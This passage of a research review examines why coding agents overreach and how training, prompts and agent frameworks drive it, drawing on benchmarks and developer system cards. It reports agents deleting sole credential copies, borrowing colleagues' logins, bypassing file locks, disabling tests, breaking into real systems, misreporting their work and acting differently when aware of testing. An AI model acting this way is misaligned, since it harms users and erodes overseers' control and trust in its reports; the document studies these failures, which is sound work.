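A model's overreach also depends on the agent framework, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and decides when it must ask for permission. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Overeager Coding Agents* with a benchmark called OverEager-Gen. An action counts as overeager if the request didn't authorise it and it either changes something or reads a file marked as sensitive. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some production passwords. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

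In the benchmark's best-known result, the researchers ran Claude Code on 76 scenarios with and without a paragraph spelling out what the user has and hasn't authorised, and changed nothing else. With GLM-4.6 as the underlying model, the share of runs with an overeager action rose from 0% to 17.1% (13 of 76) when they removed the paragraph. With Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 3.9% to 15.8%.

Users seldom write such a paragraph, so the higher figures are closer to ordinary use. But Qu and colleagues picked these scenarios by hand and treat the effect as an upper limit. When they randomised the clarity of the user's permission together with the wording, the clutter in the folder and other details, the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. For another model, MiniMax-M2.7, the rate without the paragraph was 21.1% in the first run of the hand-picked scenarios and 6.6% in the second.

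*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, looks for overreach more actively. It ran five models in each of four frameworks, 500 times per combination, and found overreach in 19.5% of the 10,000 runs. The rate ranged from 4.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex in Google's Gemini CLI to 57.2% for GLM-5 in OpenHands, an open-source framework. None of the requests was malicious. In one, the user asked for a database migration, and agents copied live production credentials into a file when they should have referred to them by name.

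The framework accounted for 56.1% of the variation between combinations. GLM-5, for example, overreached in 8.0% of runs in Claude Code and 57.2% in OpenHands. The model accounted for 20.8% of the variation, and the remaining 23.1% came from the interaction between the two, meaning that the same framework affected different models differently.

The 19.5% is an elicitation rate, not an estimate of how often agents overreach in normal use, because the researchers' system used part of each run budget on the situations that most often caused overreach and added small nudges to the requests or files. Any file that an agent added or deleted outside the expected set also counted as overreach, even if the user would have welcomed the change.

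These choices matter a great deal, as the results for Sonnet 4.6 in the two studies show:

| Framework running Sonnet 4.6 | OverEager-Gen | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands was the most restrained framework in OverEager-Gen and the least restrained in SNARE. In the earlier study, OverEager-Gen, Qu and colleagues attributed its low rate to asking before it continues. SNARE counts any stray file, so leaving behind a harmless working file would count as overeager. Both studies support the claim that the framework matters, but their results differ on which is safest.

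OverEager-Gen uses rules to flag overeager runs, but when a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those flagged were not overeager. All of these errors involved the same one of the 24 kinds of overreach.

GPT-5.3-Codex had the lowest rate of the five models in every SNARE framework, so something about the model itself, presumably its training, keeps its rate below the others'.

### Taking access

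Unneeded edits and stray files are extra output that the user can inspect and delete. An agent that uses someone else's password or removes a protection has taken access nobody gave it, and the user may never find out.

Lim and Neo tested this in their other two scenarios. In one, the agent's own login fails and a colleague's valid login is in a nearby file. Agents used the colleague's login in 1 to 6% of sessions, and DeepSeek did so most often. The true tendency may be higher, because in some sessions the agent never came across the colleague's login.

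In the other scenario, the agent has to change a file that turns out to be locked. The models overrode or worked around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. However, an agent can mistake a locked file for a fault in the setup rather than a decision someone made. When Lim and Neo added a project rule against changing locked files, DeepSeek and Terra stopped bypassing the lock entirely. Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 of 100 sessions, in one case after acknowledging the rule. In these two scenarios, a human reviewer agreed with the judges on every case where the transcript was clear enough to decide.

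Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on blocked tasks in *Knowing When to Stop*. They broke the working environment of otherwise solvable repair tasks, for example by making the disk read-only, and collected 19,371 runs from eight models. When only outside help could solve the problem, the agents saw enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, but in a third of them they kept going until they had used all 80 steps.

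A small share also tried something that the researchers class as unsafe, such as reading protected credentials or disabling a test. Every such attempt came after the agent had seen enough to know it was stuck. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person cut these attempts from 3.89% of runs to 0.68%, and the share of runs that used up all their steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. The previous section's threshold rule predicts this change, because the tool made stopping an acceptable way to finish. The tool made little difference for one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it.

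### What the developers report

Developers can also monitor their own agents, which outsiders can't do. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports permission-related violations in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. It says the models were trying to finish the user's task, not pursue a goal of their own.

One agent run can contain hundreds of completions, or single responses from the model. If each completion independently had a 0.01% chance of a violation, a run of 100 would have about a 1% chance of at least one. The 0.01% figure is an upper limit, and it could therefore be compatible with per-session rates like those in the credentials scenario. It also includes only the violations that Anthropic's monitoring caught.

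Rates are far higher in tests that ask a model to break into something. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. An earlier Anthropic review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The test instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected the models to the internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other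 cases as severe.

OpenAI's figures show how quickly these rates can change from one model to the next. The GPT-5.6 system card reports that the model went beyond users' intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still at low absolute rates. OpenAI later built a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and could go past its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI designed the test after its agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026, so the 0% is a good sign about that kind of failure but a weaker one about others.

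The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled its October release after internal tests in which it acted without users' permission and misreported what it had done. GPT-6.2 followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, which would mislead a rater who reads only the final message.

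Models may behave better when they recognise a test. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, announced in November 2026, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic hasn't estimated how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Until it does, a low rate of going beyond the request in tests is weak evidence of a low rate in use.

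### Which kind could raters have taught?

Training on rater preferences could plausibly have led agents to do extra work, because raters can see that work and like it. Suppose a user asks why a page loads slowly. One agent explains the cause, and another also fixes the code. A rater who compares the two on the spot may well pick the fix, since the page is now faster and any trouble the fix causes comes later. The same could happen when a user reports a bug that has already been fixed. A rater who doesn't know the bug is gone will probably prefer a confident patch to a reply that there is nothing to fix.

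Rater preferences could explain agents' needless edits, but the evidence doesn't make this likely. Developers only slightly preferred longer code completions, and maintainers merged larger pull requests slightly less often. For rater preferences to explain needless edits in a third or more of FixedBench tasks, training would need to have greatly magnified a small preference, or raters would need to have had a much stronger preference for patches over empty results. No published study has measured the preference for patches.

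Raters are much less likely to have directly rewarded agents for taking access. Using a borrowed password doesn't make a result look better, and most people who noticed it would object. But raters could reward it indirectly, because an agent sometimes needs that access to finish the task.

Suppose an agent can't publish its changes with its own login. In one run, it uses a colleague's login and reports that the changes are live. In another, it stops and explains the problem. Suppose that 80% of raters pick the finished run when they see only the closing messages, but only 20% do when they see the full log. If a share s of the raters see the log, the finished run wins this often:

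0.8 × (1 − s) + 0.2 × s = 0.8 − 0.6 × s

The preference data penalizes using the colleague's login only if more than half of the raters see the log. If fewer than half see it, the data rewards using the login, even though no rater approves of it.

An automatic check that the changes are live would always score the finished run 1 and the stopped run 0. Preference data can teach an agent to take access only to the extent that raters behave like such a check, judging the result and missing how the agent got it. Anthropic's report that violations served the user's task fits this account, as does the drop in unsafe attempts when Chen and colleagues gave agents another way to end a blocked run. Both findings would also fit if tests, rather than raters, rewarded finished work.

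### Why the rates don't identify the cause

A needless edit looks the same whichever stage of training encouraged it. Raters might prefer patches to empty results, or nearly every training task might have required a change. If both explanations predict needless edits in about 40% of FixedBench tasks, observing that rate gives no reason to favor one over the other. Gloaguen and colleagues think the training tasks are the likely cause, and Moonshot suspects something similar for Kimi K3, but their measurements would look much the same if raters were responsible.

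Comparing models doesn't solve the problem, because two developers' models differ in almost everything. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra were trained on different text, preference data and tasks, and any of these could explain the gap between 31 and 6 sessions with unrequested edits. In Lim and Neo's audits, the choice of scenario also affected the overreach score more than the choice of model. Each model's average differed by 0.47 to 0.67 points between its lowest- and highest-scoring scenarios, while the models differed by at most 0.43 points within any scenario.

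The same trained model can also go beyond the request at very different rates. Changing only the instructions cut GPT-5.4 mini's needless edits from 63.5% to 11.5%, and changing only the framework raised GLM-5's overreach from 8.0% to 57.2%. A single rate therefore doesn't measure the strength of a learned preference for doing more. Training can still matter, because it shapes how a model responds to instructions and frameworks.

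To trace the cause, researchers would need copies of one model saved before and after each stage of its training. They could run every copy in the same framework on the same scenarios and count extra edits separately from the access the agent took. If needless edits rose sharply after the preference stage and changed little after outcome-graded training, raters would be the likelier source. The opposite pattern would suggest that the tasks were the source. Because a later stage can strengthen or undo what an earlier one taught, the developer would also need to train some copies with one stage left out.

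## Does training on task outcomes outweigh preference data?

Training on task outcomes probably does more than preference data to make agents persist and use access nobody gave them. Grading the result rewards any step that makes success more likely, whatever else it does to the user's files. Preference data may do more to produce extras that a reader notices, such as documentation. Most of the evidence is developers' explanations of their own models, which are weaker evidence than experiments. Developers also mix the two kinds of reward, sometimes within one training run.

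### What a test rewards

Suppose a coding agent passes a task's tests 60% of the time, and one extra step, such as searching the project for other uses of a function, raises that to 63%. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the step raises the average reward from 0.60 to 0.63, so training favours it. If the reward also subtracts a penalty c for each step, training favours the extra step only when c is below 0.03.

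A gain of three points is hard to detect. A researcher would need about 4,100 runs with the step and 4,100 without it for an 80% chance of finding the difference. The same noise affects training, so training is more likely to teach steps that help a little on many tasks than steps that help a little on a few.

Tests rarely account for how many lines the agent changed, which files it should have left alone, or what the user wanted. Unnecessary changes lower the reward only when they break something the tests cover. If the reward is the pass rate, a needless refactor that lowers the pass rate by two percentage points lowers the reward by 0.02.

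Tests don't directly reward harmless, unnecessary edits either. An edit that doesn't affect the tests appears in failed runs as often as in successful ones, so its rewards and penalties cancel out over many attempts. Such edits can still become more common if they come from the same general thoroughness as the steps that do help. For example, an agent that has learned to look around a project before finishing will find more things to change.

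In many simulated tasks the tests fail until the agent changes the code, so doing nothing always scores 0. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that training tasks explain why agents edit code that already works. Adding tasks that need no change would only partly help, because an agent that made a needless edit without breaking anything would score 1, the same as an agent that left the code alone.

Simulated tasks also rarely include a person who can answer the agent's questions. Stopping to ask then scores the same as failing, so by the threshold rule described earlier, guessing has a higher expected score than asking, however unsure the agent is.

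### How Cursor trains Composer on simulated tasks

Cursor has described its outcome-graded training in some detail. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It trained the model further on code, then ran reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks. For each task, the agent works in an isolated copy of a codebase with the same tools as in Cursor's product. It makes several attempts, and training reinforces the better ones. (Cursor's training on live users' reactions, described earlier, is a separate process.)

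Besides correctness, Cursor's reward scores how succinct the code is and whether it follows good engineering practice, with smaller rewards for coding style and communication. In later stages, Cursor sampled harder tasks more often, judging difficulty by the number of turns and the amount of thinking in earlier attempts.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the same approach with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase and Composer has to rebuild it until the feature's tests pass again, so the right answer always involves writing code.

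Training on task outcomes produced habits that Cursor hadn't asked for. Composer 2 began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal, and Cursor added rewards to correct such behaviour. Composer 2.5 sometimes recovered deleted code from leftover files when it was supposed to rebuild the feature. Reading a leftover file does little harm, but the same habit of searching everything within reach could lead an agent to a password.

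A single reward at the end of a long run also does little to discourage one bad step. Cursor gives the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake barely changes the final reward, and the same would be true of one unrequested edit in a run that passes.

To target such mistakes, Cursor inserts a short hint at the point where the agent went wrong, such as a list of the available tools. The hint changes the probabilities the model assigns to its possible actions. Cursor then trains the model, on that turn only, to produce the new probabilities without the hint. In principle, developers could use this method against overreach, but a person or an AI judge would first have to decide that a step went beyond the request, because tests don't measure that.

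### What developers say causes overreach

Moonshot has given the most direct explanation. Its July 2026 announcement of Kimi K3 lists "excessive proactiveness" among the model's limitations and attributes it to training that particularly emphasized long, challenging tasks (Kimi, 2026). When K3 runs into a minor problem or an unclear request, it may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Moonshot advises users who need firm boundaries to write them into the agent's instructions.

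Moonshot has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product, and K3 made the most unrequested edits of the three models in Lim and Neo's audits. But the company doesn't compare K3 with a version trained on shorter tasks, so its explanation is an informed guess.

The explanation is also more informative about which tasks Moonshot chose than about who or what graded them. Moonshot's earlier model, described in *Kimi K2* (2025), learned from both checkable results and its own judgments against written criteria. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), the newer model's technical report, mentions reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks but doesn't give proportions. Some of K3's long tasks may therefore have been graded by judges as well as by tests.

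In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding to the model's eagerness to finish the task and its permissive reading of instructions, treating an action as allowed unless something clearly prohibits it. OpenAI suspects that seriously unwanted actions were more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 partly because Sol was more persistent at the highest reasoning settings. System prompts that stressed persistence could make the problem worse.

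In one case, a user authorised a model to delete three named virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others, killed the processes running on them and removed working files without asking. A check that counted three cleaned-up machines would have scored this as a success.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar change in a model trained for long tasks, which often kept trying at obstacles where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. Anthropic's view that its models broke permissions to finish users' tasks also fits this pattern. But persistence alone doesn't show which kind of training caused it, because raters who like finished work could also encourage it.

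OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, shows that stronger agents don't have to overreach more. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports changes to alignment at several stages, from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. To compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own coding traffic up to the final turn and let each model continue. It also tested both models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions.

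| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misalignment flags in coding tasks | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Workplace tests with an unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same tests, with a policy on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The approval policy more than halved Sol's rate but made little difference to Astra's, which suggests that Astra had learned much of the restraint in training. Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, and OpenAI's monitor flagged it for searching for credentials more often than it flagged Sol. OpenAI changed too many things at once to show which one helped. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, but serious flags fell by about as much in tasks where neither model showed this awareness.

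### Do useful habits become general ones?

Trying again after a failure, reading more files and looking for another approach can help with almost any task, while knowing a particular library helps with only a few. If training reinforces whatever helps most often, it should strengthen these general habits most, and the agent may then apply them to requests where nobody wanted them.

Ajeya Cotra made a well-known version of this argument in 2022 about a hypothetical model trained with human feedback on many kinds of tasks. The argument doesn't depend on automatic tests, because people who reward good results without seeing how the agent got them would reinforce the same habits.

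Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised a related idea in their work on power-seeking. Suppose an agent can accept being shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among three others. If the four outcomes have random values, then three times out of four the agent has to keep running to reach the best one. Many different goals therefore favour keeping options open, which access and resources help an agent do.

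One reply is that the mathematical result describes the best possible behaviour for randomly chosen goals. Developers choose their rewards, and training finds behaviour that scores well on particular tasks, which may not be the best possible. Training rewards taking extra access only if the tasks make it useful. If every simulated task comes with all the permissions it needs, borrowing a password doesn't raise the pass rate.

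Step penalties also limit such habits, though not completely. Suppose that a solved task earns 1, that 1 task in 100 is impossible without extra access, and that looking for that access always solves it but reduces the reward by 0.02. An agent that looks for extra access in every task gains 0.01 per task on average and loses 0.02, while an agent that looks only when it is blocked gains 0.98 each time. Training would therefore remove indiscriminate searching but keep the habit of seeking access when stuck. This matches what Chen and colleagues found in their blocked tasks, where every unsafe attempt came after the agent had seen enough to know it couldn't proceed.

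Another reply is that restraint can generalise too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to teach a model beneficial traits. The model improved on dozens of benchmarks of aligned behaviour, including in areas it was not trained on. If habits spread in this way, rewarding a model for asking before a risky step might make it ask more often in other situations.

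Instructions and agent frameworks strongly affect how much agents overreach, which suggests that training teaches agents when to persist as well as how much. A request that looks like a training task, such as a bug report, may trigger more action than a casual question. This would limit the harm in ordinary conversation but not in long unattended jobs, which most resemble the training tasks.

### What happens when steps have a cost

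Developers have their own reasons to discourage long runs, since tokens and tool calls cost money and users dislike waiting. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), an agent that searches the web earned its reward for a correct answer, reduced at each earlier step by a factor γ between 0 and 1. In a correct run of T steps, step i receives:

r × γ^(T − i)

Moonshot doesn't give its value for γ. If γ were 0.98, the first step of a ten-step run would earn 0.83, and the first step of a 23-step run, the agent's average length, would earn 0.64. A shorter correct run therefore gets more credit.

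The discount discourages steps that add little, but it still leaves room for useful ones. If one more step raises the success rate from 60% to 63%, it multiplies the first step's expected credit by 1.05 × γ, which increases the credit as long as γ is above about 0.952. Moonshot also taught the agent to use its tools by writing training tasks that were impossible or very inefficient to solve without particular tools. An early version trained to manage its memory took 30% more steps and performed better.

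Composer 2's penalty works differently, because each additional step costs less than the one before:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. The added penalty for a small increase in x is proportional to (1 + kx)^(−q). Suppose x is the number of steps, k is 0.1, q is 0.5 and the developer scales the penalty so that the first step adds 0.05.

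| Steps already taken | Approximate cost of the next step | Worth a three-point gain in the pass rate? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | No |
| 30 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 150 | 0.0125 | Yes |

With these settings, a step that adds three points becomes worthwhile after about 18 steps. Cursor chose this shape for the penalty so that the agent would be quick on easy tasks and think longer on hard ones. The penalty therefore restrains an agent least in long runs, where OpenAI and Moonshot report trouble.

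Penalties like these are based on an agent's effort, regardless of its effects. A command that rewrites fifty files is penalized about as much as a command that rewrites one. Reading a file before editing it adds to the penalty, as does taking an extra turn to ask the user a question. A step penalty could therefore reduce an agent's tool use while encouraging it to guess. Cursor rewards succinct code separately, and its "eager editing" test checks whether the model leaves code alone when a user only asks a question. The results in its report are for coding benchmarks, so they don't show how well this worked.

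### When preference training comes later

Some developers apply preference training after outcome-graded training, as DeepSeek did with R1. Preference training can reverse an earlier habit, but how far depends on how strongly it is applied. Suppose outcome-graded training leaves an agent making an unrequested edit 90% of the time, and a reward model scores the restrained version 0.3 higher. In the exact solution described earlier, with β at 0.1, the odds of the edit fall by a factor of about 20, and the agent makes it 31% of the time. With β at 1, it still makes the edit 87% of the time.

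If the agent starts out making the edit 99.9% of the time, the same preference with β at 0.1 lowers that rate only to 98%. A habit that strong is also hard to correct with comparisons, because raters will almost never see an attempt without the edit. If raters instead prefer the unrequested edit by 0.3, the late stage raises the agent's rate from 90% to over 99%.

Preference training on chat may also have little effect on how agents act. Raters who compare two explanations of a bug never see an agent skip a confirmation or change a permission. Preference training can correct overreach only if its data includes agent runs and raters can see what the agents did.

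OpenAI has been adding judgments about an agent's conduct to outcome-graded training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning on its most capable models, including better reward models for detecting and discouraging unsafe behaviour across tasks. These reward models can penalize an agent for taking access it should not have, even when the task's tests pass.

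### How much weight each signal gets

Cases where task outcomes and preference data disagree show which has more influence better than the amount of data does, because an agent can attempt the same checkable task many times and receive a new reward each time.

Suppose the total reward is the test result plus w times a reward model's score. An extra step raises the pass rate by three percentage points but lowers the reward model's score by 0.1 because it touches files outside the request. The agent gains 0.03 − 0.1 × w, so training discourages the step only if w is above 0.3. If the reward model scores only the final message and so gives the step no penalty, training won't discourage the step at any value of w.

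Preference data also gains influence as the agent improves. When every attempt at a task passes the tests, only differences in style, length and communication affect training. When Composer began to get most training problems right, Cursor selected and created harder ones. Harder problems restore the influence of the tests, and they may also make the agent more persistent.

The training algorithm can also magnify a small penalty for length. GRPO compares each attempt's score with its group's average, then divides the difference by the spread of the scores. Suppose four of eight attempts score 1.00 and four score 0.99 because they were slightly longer. After division, the shorter attempts get +1 and the longer ones get −1. A group with four passes and four failures gives the same numbers, so a slight difference in length counts as much as the difference between success and failure.

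Cursor dropped the division for this reason. It also removed a length adjustment from the standard method because the adjustment introduces its own length bias. An agent's footprint can therefore grow or shrink because of a technical choice unrelated to what raters like or what tests check.

### Telling the two sources apart

The kind of excess can suggest which training caused it. Documentation and a polished closing summary don't help an agent pass hidden tests, so a habit of producing them more plausibly comes from raters, AI judges or the human examples that a model copies. Using someone else's login suggests training on outcomes, for the reasons given earlier. Extra tests could come from either source, because they look careful to a rater and also help an agent find its own mistakes. In Goel and colleagues' Python tasks, most of the extra lines were in test files, so the total size of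 a patch is weak evidence of which kind of training enlarged it.

A stronger test would change one part of the outcome-graded stage and keep the preference data the same. A developer could train one copy of a model with a step cost of 0.01 and another with 0.05, or give one copy a set of tasks where the right answer is to change nothing and the grader checks the patch. If needless edits fell sharply with those tasks, the original tasks would be a cause. Changing only the preference data, for example by showing raters full logs for half of the pairs, would measure the raters' influence in the same way.

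*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison across checkpoints for a related trait, a model's tendency to do what it thinks its grader rewards even when the user or developer wants something else. The checkpoints are copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at several points during reinforcement learning that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

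The researchers trained two versions of each copy on invented documents. The first version's documents described a grader that rewarded a compact way of writing loops in Python, and another authority, such as the user, that preferred ordinary loops. The second version's documents swapped these preferences. If the first version wrote compact loops 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in favour of the grader would be 50 points. To check the method, they applied it to a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 before that training.

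The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow from early to late copies of o3, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. The late copy's honesty also depended much more on what the model believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model could finish the task only by using a restricted tool that it had promised a supervisor not to use.

This is evidence that outcome-graded training can make a model prioritize its grader over its user, but Højmark and colleagues didn't measure overreach. A model that follows its grader would overreach if it predicted that the grader would reward finishing the work by any means, and might hold back if it predicted that the grader would check for unrequested changes. Because the run included no safety training, the results also don't show whether later preference training would shrink the gap or only teach the model that its grader now rewards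 restraint.

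## Can restraint be taught by writing it into the reward?

Training can teach a model to make smaller code edits if the reward depends on their size, and in most experiments this hasn't made the model worse at fixing bugs. But those experiments used single functions, and most of the bugs had a small known fix. A reward for staying within the user's request is harder to write.

### Measuring excess when the smallest fix is known

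In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 working Python functions, for example by changing a "<" to a "<=" or shifting a list index by one. Reversing the changes repairs the function, so the researchers knew a minimal fix in advance. Half of these fixes change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

They checked correctness with each function's tests and measured excess separately. Excess is the share of the function's tokens that the model changed, minus the share that the minimal fix changes, not counting comments. A score of 0.30 means the model changed about 30 percentage points more of the function than it had to.

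One function needed a one-line correction, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and handling for missing values. Its version and the one-line fix passed the same five tests.

Three developers also usually found repairs with less excess easier to review. They compared 100 pairs of correct repairs, and the majority favored the one with less excess in 94.8% of the pairs where a majority had a preference.

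The table shows some of the 50 model settings, all with reasoning switched on. "Instructed" means the request also included an instruction to preserve the existing code.

| Model | Passed the tests | Excess | Excess when instructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.060 | 0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.8% | 0.094 | 0.059 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.097 | 0.048 |
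| GLM 5.1 | 87.5% | 0.100 | 0.070 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85.0% | 0.149 | 0.079 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 0.226 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 0.228 |

Of the 50 settings, Opus 4.6 had the least excess and GPT-5 the most. The models that changed least also tended to pass the most tests. Neither reasoning nor larger size reliably reduced excess. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the ranking may have changed.

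Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the 530 correct repairs with the most excess. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% rewrote the computation instead of patching it, and 24% added features such as richer plots. Another 35% changed what the function returned or what else it affected, even though the tests still passed. (A repair could have several labels.)

### What one added clause does

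The instruction behind the last column adds "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the ordinary request to fix and complete the function. Excess fell in all 50 settings, from 0.195 to 0.131 on average, and the share of repairs that passed rose by 2.3 percentage points.

Stricter wording that set a limit of three edited lines cut excess further in Qwen3-14B, an open model, from 0.123 to 0.024, with the pass rate almost unchanged at about 79%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that over-editing is a default that users can change rather than a limit on what models can do.

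Instructions don't always work this well. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, frontier models including GPT-5.1-Codex passed over 76% of tests, but their edit precision stayed below 45% even when the instructions asked for minimal debugging. Edit precision falls when a model makes unnecessary edits. Users also have to remember to ask for restraint, which is the main reason to train it into the model.

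### What a reward for correctness alone teaches

Developers' accounts suggest that outcome-graded training makes agents do more, but they rarely compare a model before and after that training. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for code repair in *QiMeng-PRepair*. They had small models plant bugs in correct programs, then trained them to repair the buggy programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. With a reward for correctness alone, the models repaired more programs but also rewrote more of each one. Late in training, the edits amounted to more than 60% of the program's lines.

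The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A "small" repair changes no more lines than the reference fix.

| Training | Python: correct | Python: correct and small | Verilog: correct | Verilog: correct and small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness reward | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Correctness and size reward | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

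No raters were involved in this training, so raters' preference for large patches can't explain the growth in edits. Ke and colleagues think the models learned to rewrite the program until something worked instead of finding the bug. A model that returns a whole short function loses nothing by rewriting it. Rewriting an entire project would be much harder for an agent, so the effect may be weaker on larger projects.

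### Adding size to the reward

Ke and colleagues' size penalty is small. A failed repair earns 0, and a correct one earns 1 minus a penalty of at most 0.05, so a bulky correct repair always earns more than a failed one. The penalty depends on how the repair's size compares with the other correct attempts at the same task, so the method doesn't need a reference fix. The penalty applies only when at least 80% of the attempts succeed. Raising the maximum penalty to 0.25 lowered the Python pass rate from 91.2% to 88.8%.

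Zhu and colleagues used a harsher reward. If e is the excess, the reward is:

- 0.1 − e if the repair passes the tests
- −0.2 if it fails

Suppose the function in the bug example has 100 tokens, and the fix changes one of them. Four attempts at it, none of which alters the function's length, would earn:

| Attempt | Excess (e) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the one token | 0 | 0.10 |
| Also changes 20 other tokens | 0.20 | −0.10 |
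| Also changes 40 other tokens | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Leaves the bug in place | does not count | −0.20 |

A correct repair with an excess above 0.3 gets a lower reward than a failed one. That is tolerable when every task has a tiny fix, but it would be a poor rule for work that needs a large change.

Zhu and colleagues compared this reward with three other ways of training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copied the minimal fixes. In a variant, it copied the smallest correct repairs among its own attempts. DPO used pairs of the model's correct repairs, with the smallest marked as preferred over the largest. They tested each version on 20 kinds of bug that had not appeared in training.

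| Training method | Passed, familiar bugs | Passed, unfamiliar bugs | Excess, unfamiliar bugs | Change in general coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying minimal fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Copying its own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

The model trained to copy minimal fixes had mostly learned to undo the bugs it had seen. It repaired only a minority of unfamiliar bugs, and its low excess was measured only on those. Reinforcement learning worked best, with about the same pass rate as DPO, roughly half the excess and no loss of general coding ability.

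The DPO result matters most for preference data because its training pairs are what a developer would collect from raters who always chose the smaller of two correct repairs. On familiar bugs, DPO left even less excess than reinforcement learning (0.021 against 0.046), but it didn't carry over as well to unfamiliar ones. In a rerun with one bug per program, DPO cut excess from 0.089 to 0.013, but the pass rate fell from 74.5% to 64.0%. Reinforcement learning cut excess to 0.024 with a pass rate of 75.3%. One likely reason is that both repairs in every DPO pair were correct, so the model could learn from them to edit less but not to recognize when a smaller edit would fail.

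The reward's size term also improved correctness. Reinforcement learning with the full reward produced a model that passed 78.2% of the unfamiliar bugs with an excess of 0.050, compared with 73.5% and 0.189 without the size term.

The smaller edits also carried over to real bugs in Java, although the training used planted bugs in Python. The 4-billion-parameter model went from 52 edited tokens per repair to 35, while its pass rate went from 7.4% to 7.0%. The small change in pass rate is reassuring about side effects, but the model fixed too few of these bugs to show much about difficult repairs.

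### Code that another model wrote

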